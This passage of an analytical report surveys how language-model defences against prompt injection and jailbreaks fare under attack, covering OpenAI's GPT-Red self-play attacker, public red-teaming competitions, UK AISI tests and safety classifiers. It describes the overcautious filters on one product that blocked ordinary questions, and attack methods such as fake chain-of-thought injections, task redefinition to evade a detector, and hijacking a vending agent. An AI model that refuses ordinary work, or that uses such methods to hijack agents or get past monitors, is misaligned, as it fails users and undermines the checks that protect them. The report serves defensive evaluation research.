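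Nasr and colleagues explain the results for all three retrained language models by arguing that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones. This explanation fits Meta SecAlign and StruQ, both defences against prompt injection, but it fits circuit breakers less well because that method does not train on attacks.

Optimising against an attacker during training was not enough for language models either. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers trained it with a min-max objective, much like Mądry and colleagues'. Nasr and colleagues' attacker model evaded Data Sentinel by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and the defended system then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one. Min-max training protects only against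 the kinds of attack that its inner search can find, and no known search covers everything a person might write.

### Why the same test is harder for language

A re-test of an image defence can give a clear result because it uses the same pictures, budget and definition of an error as the original test. Nasr and colleagues had to use a different procedure for each group of language-model defences, and they warn that the resulting figures are not necessarily comparable.

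Rando and colleagues argue that this difficulty is inherent in the subject. Researchers do not agree on what counts as an attack. A user who types harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets forbidden output, but has revealed no new weakness. In some threat models, the attacker can also retrain the defended model or delete parts of it. Such changes would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong, but a retrained language model may still supply the dangerous information the attacker wants.

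The tested system may also change, because companies update their models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders cannot inspect. If an attack stops working, the company may have made the model more robust or only blocked that prompt. Success is easier to define for prompt injection, but measuring it requires a realistic simulated workplace, which is expensive to build.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science study narrow, formal problems, as was once possible with images by limiting how much an attack could change the pixels. One example is a jailbreak limited to a prefix of fixed length. Howe and colleagues' attacks were similarly limited to ten added tokens.

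### How much effort to allow the attacker

Athalye and colleagues reject any artificial limit on the attacker's compute. They do not consider a defence more robust because finding an attack against it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues also assume a large compute budget, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that many real systems are secure only because breaking them takes too much computation. But by that they mean more computation than present technology can supply, which is far more than a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

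Defenders can argue that real attackers have to pay for queries, risk losing their accounts and may give up. Rando and colleagues, who criticise this position, describe a version of it in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards to make failures rarer. They agree that this approach has clearly protected users from harmful content, but object that outsiders cannot properly test complicated and secret safeguards, so nobody can tell how much security they add.

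Extra effort is real protection when every attack needs new work and earns little, as with most spam, but it protects much less when one success does serious damage or attackers can share a working prompt. The size of the increase also matters. Retraining Llama as Meta SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, which would deter few attackers. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request to expose planted instructions, had a larger but inconsistent effect in the human competition. The success rate of submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting.

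The dispute over unlimited attackers therefore matters less for these twelve defences than it might seem. In the prompt-injection tests, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its median first success came within 110 queries for every combination of model and defence. A limit of a few hundred queries would have left most of the results unchanged. The search had some help that a real attacker might lack, such as the filters' confidence scores, so a real attack could need more queries.

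## A laboratory's own report: the GPT-Red training run

Language models trained on fixed collections of attacks did badly when Nasr and colleagues re-tested them. In OpenAI's GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues, including Milad Nasr, describe a training run designed to keep producing new attacks. They report that it used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, and they call it the largest published run of its kind devoted to safety. That makes it the best available test of how far added compute can go.

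They do not give the amount in FLOPs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a separate automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of an A100's peak speed, that is 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 180 times the training compute of the record CIFAR-10 classifier.

OpenAI had trained attacker models before GPT-Red, including the one in Beutel, Xiao and colleagues' *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. Precursors of GPT-Red then supplied attacks for training production models. The GPT-Red paper says this began with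 GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's blog post announcing GPT-Red and Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) say it began with GPT-5.3. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.2 was trained on these attacks, but both accounts imply that GPT-5.1 was not.

### Trying out an attack

GPT-Red mainly attacks agents that read untrusted material. It can change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text that its attack will replace.

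GPT-Red writes a draft to a file and submits the file to a query tool. The tool inserts the draft into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did. Often it also returns comments from judge models and the probabilities that the defender gave to each token. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. In one exercise, the defender was guarding a secret four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red learned to rule out whole groups of possibilities at a time. Even halving the possibilities with each question finds one number among 10,000 in 14 questions, whereas guessing one PIN at a time could take thousands of tries.

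Wallace and colleagues tested this tool with an attacker they did not train further. With the same number of queries, revising an attack succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the gap grew with more queries. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite for PAIR, probably because their attacker was much smaller.

### The self-play loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, the files that go with it and one of several defenders.
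2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and a goal, such as making the agent send a secret key to an outside website.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts with the query tool and submits its final attack. The trial runs do not count.
4. Automatic checks examine the attack. If it breaks the limits on what the attacker may change, GPT-Red gets no reward.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
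6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but bungles the task, both can go without.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

This is Mądry and colleagues' training loop with GPT-Red in place of PGD. The main difference is that GPT-Red gets better at attacking during training, while PGD is a fixed procedure. Self-play for language models also predates GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues describe their contribution as greatly scaling up earlier versions.

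In smaller trial runs, the attack success rate rose each time the attacker found a new trick, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker first used plain commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it discovered the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which planted text imitates the notes a reasoning model writes to itself, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own.

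With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, the same problem Perez and colleagues had in 2022. Using several defenders with different strengths helped. After a run against nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Attackers trained without updating the defenders did worse, succeeding mainly against the defender they had practised on, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

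For the final run, GPT-Red started from the parameters of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models.

### Ordinary tasks as attack scenarios

A run this large needs a great many scenarios. Wallace and colleagues got most of them by converting tasks OpenAI already used to train its models' general abilities. They interrupted the defender while it was reading a web page, email, calendar entry or code file, and let the attacker edit part of that material. In some versions the attacker had to submit a picture, such as a receipt, that still contained the facts the user needed. The conversion is a refinement in this report's sense, but without it the run would have lacked varied scenarios for much of the added compute.

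For direct prompt injections, the developer gives the defender a rule, such as never to output a certain word, and a program checks whether the defender broke it. Attackers learned to exploit unclear rules. One rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Some recorded successes therefore come from faults in the rule or the checker, and training on them may teach a defender little about real attacks.

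### People, a prompted model and a trained one

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection. The defender was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. The two percentages come from the blog post, and the comparisons between them come from the paper.

| Attacker | Success | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
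| People | 13% of scenarios | – |
| GPT-5.5, one attack without queries | About the same as people | A recent general-purpose model |
| GPT-5.5 with the query tool | Much higher | More compute per attack, and a way to use it |
| GPT-Red with the query tool | 84% of scenarios | Self-play training |

The second row is close to an experiment proposed earlier, which was to run the 2022 procedure with a 2026 model. GPT-5.5 wrote its attack from a prompt, without seeing any replies from the defender, like the simplest of Perez and colleagues' attackers. It only matched people, so general progress in language models did not by itself produce GPT-Red's lead. The reverse experiment, self-play with a 2022 model, is missing.

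The last two rows are partly matched. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, so its training helped, but it also tended to make more queries when allowed. In a separate test, both attackers tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. With the same number of tokens, they did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress. Since GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, a token should take about the same compute with either model. Neither comparison includes the compute used to train GPT-Red.

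The human figure is the least comparable, because GPT-Red could test its attack many times before submitting it and the comparison did not equalise effort. A group of people can also find many attacks even if their average is low, as the participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition did. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

GPT-Red succeeded outside the laboratory's own test scenarios. It attacked Vendy, an agent built by the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

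### Three attackers for training a defender

Training against a stronger attacker does not necessarily make a defender more robust, so the researchers also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker and tested them on direct injections kept out of training. The first attacker was a frozen model with a prompt, the second was a frozen model with the query tool, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust.

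The second attacker uses more compute per attack than the first. The third adds a design in which attacks keep changing as the defender learns, but it also adds compute, because the attacker has to learn too. Wallace and colleagues do not report how much compute each run used. A frozen attacker with the tool and enough extra queries to match the third run's total compute might have closed some of the gap. The finding that attackers trained alone were narrower is better evidence for the design, because those runs also trained the attacker.

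These experiments used a smaller defender and only the rule-breaking tasks. The full-scale training was run only once, with no comparison runs that left out the varied defenders or the converted tasks, or that used different amounts of compute. The paper therefore shows that the whole combination works and that several of its parts help at small scale, but not how fast robustness rises with compute.

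### What each failure rate counts

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. According to the blog post, GPT-Red had already finished its own training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the self-play loop. GPT-5.6's training was closer to PIPETTE's, with a large and varied supply of attacks from an attacker trained against other models.

The reported failure rates for GPT-5.6 range from zero to almost one half.

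| Test | Failures | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | All attempts |
| GPT-Red attacking the competition scenarios afresh | Under 4% | All attempts |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% | Attacks from an attacker that specialised in them |
| Hardest held-out sets | 11% to just under 50% | Attacks chosen for strength, or on unfamiliar tasks |
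| People's attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% | Saved attacks |

The first two rows average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. The "under 4%" is probably the 3.77% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) quotes for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Terra and Luna, the smaller two, failed 3.32% and 2.94% of the time, so the larger model was not more robust here. The 3.77% is a share of attempts, so it cannot be compared directly with the 84% above, which is a share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 44% of scenarios. The real share could be lower, because a few easy scenarios may account for most of the successes, or higher, because GPT-Red learns from each attempt.

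The hardest sets are designed to have a high failure rate. For one of them, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, they held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding out of the training entirely. Faulty labels and ambiguous cases also keep any model from a perfect score. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

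A developer who wants to know what happens when an attack is both unfamiliar and strong can learn more from the hardest sets than from the 0.05% figure. Results on those sets are consistent with Wallace and colleagues' judgement that robustness "remains far from solved".

### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red

Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. But the two models are several releases apart and differ in many ways besides this training. The choice of attacks also exaggerates the gain, because they were picked for their success against older models, which made the test easier for GPT-5.6.

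A closer comparison is with OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as that model on the hardest direct-injection benchmark. This comparison avoids some of the other differences between releases, but the earlier model had probably trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so it measures the effect of more such training rather than the effect of having any. Isolating the effect of GPT-Red's attacks would require a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without them, which OpenAI has not reported. OpenAI does report that the model's general abilities held steady and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests, so the gains are unlikely to have come from the model doing less.

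The second row of the table is the strongest evidence. GPT-Red attacked each model afresh, starting with GPT-5.3, and its success rate fell with every release. But GPT-Red also generated the training data, so a model could learn to resist its attacks and remain vulnerable to different ones. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and training a comparable attacker would take a laboratory's budget.

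### Outside attacks since July

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, provides a partial check. Its results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are based on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. In an estimated 27.0% of scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the average failure rate was at least 2.1% per attempt, which is compatible with OpenAI's own figure of 3.77%.

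OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red approach further for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and here the results of the two tests differ more. On OpenAI's own indirect tests, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the share of scenarios with at least one failure fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. Some of the difference comes from the measures, since such a share tends to fall more slowly than an average over attempts. The rest is what we would expect if defenders learned more about their usual attacker than about others. Astra still improved substantially against outside attacks, though it also had other new robustness training.

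Independent opinion has been fairly favourable. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising, and expected human expertise to remain important. In June, before the paper appeared, the programmer Willison (2026) judged that laboratories' training against injections seemed to make attacks much harder, but his example was a test of a Claude model, which is not evidence about GPT-Red. A separate group of researchers reported finding the fake chain-of-thought attack at around the same time, in work that won a prize in an OpenAI competition. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found it first. Either way, people were able to find the attack too, so a company that relied on GPT-Red alone would not have been the only one to know about it for long.

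GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a system card for updated versions of the models in ChatGPT, reported that these versions resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI ran those tests at the lowest reasoning settings and called the results provisional. The card also lists a perfect score on an older, fixed set of indirect prompt injections, but GPT-5.3 had already scored 99.8% on that set.

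## Observation of deployed systems: competitions, institute tests and system cards

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 relied heavily on attacks from the same attacker model that had supplied its training data. Outsiders have also attacked finished models in public competitions and in tests by government institutes. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results cover the products people use, but without control groups they are better evidence of whether robustness has improved than of why it has.

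### Two public competitions

Gray Swan ran two large competitions in which people attacked AI agents in simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025, which allowed both direct and indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which allowed only indirect ones. In the second competition, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

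| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

The second competition used newer models and set attackers a harder goal, so its almost equal average success rate doesn't show that models had stopped improving. The differences between models are more informative. In the second competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13.

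General capability explained little of this. In each competition, a model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better, but Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. Howe and colleagues also found that size alone did not reliably make models more robust. Developers keep most details of their training secret, so the competitions can't show whether the most robust families used better methods or put more compute into safety training.

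Two laboratory gains looked weaker in the competitions. Longer reasoning had sharply reduced attack success in Zaremba and colleagues' simplest tests, but in the first competition it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Meta had retrained Meta SecAlign 70B to resist prompt injections, but Dziemian and colleagues include it in a group of open models they describe as generally less robust.

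Both teams then replayed successful attacks on many models. When given attacks from the first competition, models broke the rules in 20–60% of scenarios after one query, and most models did so in nearly all scenarios within ten queries. An attacker with a collection of proven prompts therefore needs little skill. In the second competition, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

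Replaying saved attacks can also exaggerate progress. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%, but participants had tailored some of the attacks to the older model and none to the newer one. Gray Swan gives each sponsoring laboratory the attacks on its own models, so a later perfect score on saved attacks, such as GPT-5.6's, may mainly reflect what the developer learned from them.

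Competition participants were already planting fake reasoning in the spring of 2025, more than a year before the GPT-Red paper. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with discovering the fake chain-of-thought attack. In the second competition, planting fake reasoning was the most successful strategy, working in 4.3% of the attempts that used it.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest tests indirect prompt injection against agents, and all the public models have their guardrails on. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and that models have since become substantially more robust. He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them, because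 attacking an agent takes more technical skill to set up. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect a change in the attackers.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk. At 1% per attempt, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, which gives the 63% chance of at least one success mentioned earlier. In general, that chance is

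1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where q is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed is a large improvement, but an attacker can offset it by making ten times as many attempts.

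Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would have had at least one success, but participants succeeded in only 35%. Most successes evidently came from the easier scenarios, and participants may also have spread their attempts unevenly. The differences in difficulty also help explain the power law in the number of attempts that Hughes and colleagues measured.

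For every model, total successes rose almost in proportion to attempts. The total includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it shows that further attempts kept succeeding, but not that participants kept finding new weaknesses. With an indirect injection, the attacker may not need to repeat the attack, because many agents can read the same planted text. If 1,000 agents read a planted web page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the page hijacks five of them on average.

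These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Participants in the second competition could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker would often have to find out. But they had only one turn to influence the agent.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. A publicly known technique worked on the first, but the second required a new one. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

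The 40-fold increase comes from one measurement for each of two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Protection can be much weaker in other subjects, even within the same model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these tests, describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

AISI attributes the progress to the effort and resources companies put into safeguards, including extra training, separate monitoring models and quick fixes for newly found jailbreaks. It found little evidence that greater capability helped by itself. Effort and resources include staff time as well as compute, so explaining progress as either ideas or compute can easily miss the work of people who spend months finding and fixing faults.

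Published times for developing a universal jailbreak show no clear further increase since then. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop one for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours.

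The 2025 and 2026 times are not directly comparable, partly because hacking knowledge has more legitimate uses than knowledge of biological weapons and is therefore harder to block without refusing harmless requests. The testers' methods have also changed. The Indian Express' 2026 article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until its safeguards failed. Six hours with good automated tools may be a much stronger attack than six hours by hand.

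### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the monitoring models that AISI credits. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written description of forbidden and permitted content. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's reply as it appears (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). When a new danger arises, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples. Training also uses altered copies of the examples and large collections of harmless text, which help limit false alarms.

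Human testers spent over 3,700 hours attacking this system and found only one fully successful attack, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then defeated the system with an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which the attacker learns only whether each input was blocked. With so little feedback, the attack probably needs many queries, which a developer might notice. Even so, the human testing was not enough to predict the result of a new automated attack, much as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested.

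*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor. It judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. It also adds linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. Probes need little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Small classifiers check every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

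Using two stages saves compute because the large classifier judges only the exchanges that the first stage passes on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first stage takes 1% as much compute as the large classifier and passes on 1.5% of exchanges. The average compute is then 1% + 1.5% = 2.5% of that needed to run the large classifier every time, a 40-fold reduction. Perez and Sharma report a reduction of the same size for their whole system, compared with their own single-stage classifier that judges whole exchanges. The disadvantage is that the large classifier can't catch anything the first stage doesn't pass on.

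In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This definition of success is strict, since an attack that got seven such answers would not count. In ordinary use, the system refused 0.05% of exchanges.

Filters on some later products interrupted users far more often. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's safeguards and went to an older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives the example of a user who asked what protein was. The filters covered biology, hacking and AI development, and Anthropic had deliberately made them cautious. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reports that the next model's filters were triggered 85% less often, partly because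 Anthropic had begun to allow source code analysis. A change in the rate of false refusals can therefore result from a new policy as well as a better classifier.

Screening by a separate model is hard to count as a new idea in 2025. Image researchers were building detectors by 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier to reject violent sentences in 2022. In this report, generating the training examples and running another model on every exchange both count as added compute.

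However, extra compute clearly can't explain the 2026 version, which used much less compute than its baseline while its developers reported better robustness. Most of the changes are refinements. The probes have the best claim to being a new principle because they inspect the defended model's internals, an approach that Ball and colleagues' impossibility results for filters don't rule out. But researchers had already used probes for other purposes. The most reasonable description is that generated data made an old idea strong, and refinements then reduced the compute it needed. Measuring each component's contribution more exactly would require the same red-teamers to attack versions with one component removed.

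### Results published in 2026

The latest figures cover different attacks, so the number of attempts matters as much as the percentage.

| Developer and model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injections | 15 | 2.0% success |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Injections from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | 15 | Success in 8.5% of scenarios |
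| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combinations of known jailbreaks | 1,500 | 249 universal jailbreaks |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | The same combinations | 1,500 | 448 universal jailbreaks |

The first two results come from system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also gives Anthropic's scores for earlier models on the same test: 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards against misuse, so a difference of 0.2 points between models probably means little. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is better evidence of progress. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to interpret because the two companies may have used different sets of attacks.

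Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model in the comparison. These tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in production.

Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, resisted adaptive injections in coding and computer-use environments about as well as the larger Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark it did worse than Opus 5.5, mostly when operating graphical interfaces. It refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for its predecessor, even as the refusal rate for harmless questions fell from 3.05% to 0.82%.

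Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models became easier to jailbreak during development, and OpenAI then adjusted what they refuse.

The figures for Google and xAI come from the nonprofit FAR.AI, which Gleave runs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,000 random combinations of public jailbreak techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

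On Grok and Gemini, knowing which techniques to combine mattered more than the number of attempts. Random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, while expert-guided attacks yielded 385 and 231 from half as many attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect result also shows how much such results depend on the attackers, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in pre-release versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. Resistance to known techniques is still useful, because many attackers will try nothing else. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure covers only one known attack.

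Outsiders can't easily check most of these numbers. Gray Swan keeps its strongest attacks private, with good reason, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on the test. But this means outsiders can't judge how varied the attacks are, or how closely they resemble those a developer has already received.

### Several safeguards at once

Opus 5's best result came from a test of browser agents, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. According to The Decoder, the test used two additional safeguards, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time, so the zero was partly due to the safeguards. The rate for the older Sonnet 5 without them was only 0.93%.

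Publishing both figures shows how much protection the safeguards add to the model's own, but not how much each safeguard contributes. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. A developer has to test the safeguards separately and together to know which case applies.

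Anthropic could already run one such comparison. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like their predecessors, are the same model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If the same people attacked both for the same number of hours, the difference in results would show how much protection Fable's stricter filters add. Few outsiders could run that experiment because Anthropic has limited direct access to Mythos models to vetted users.
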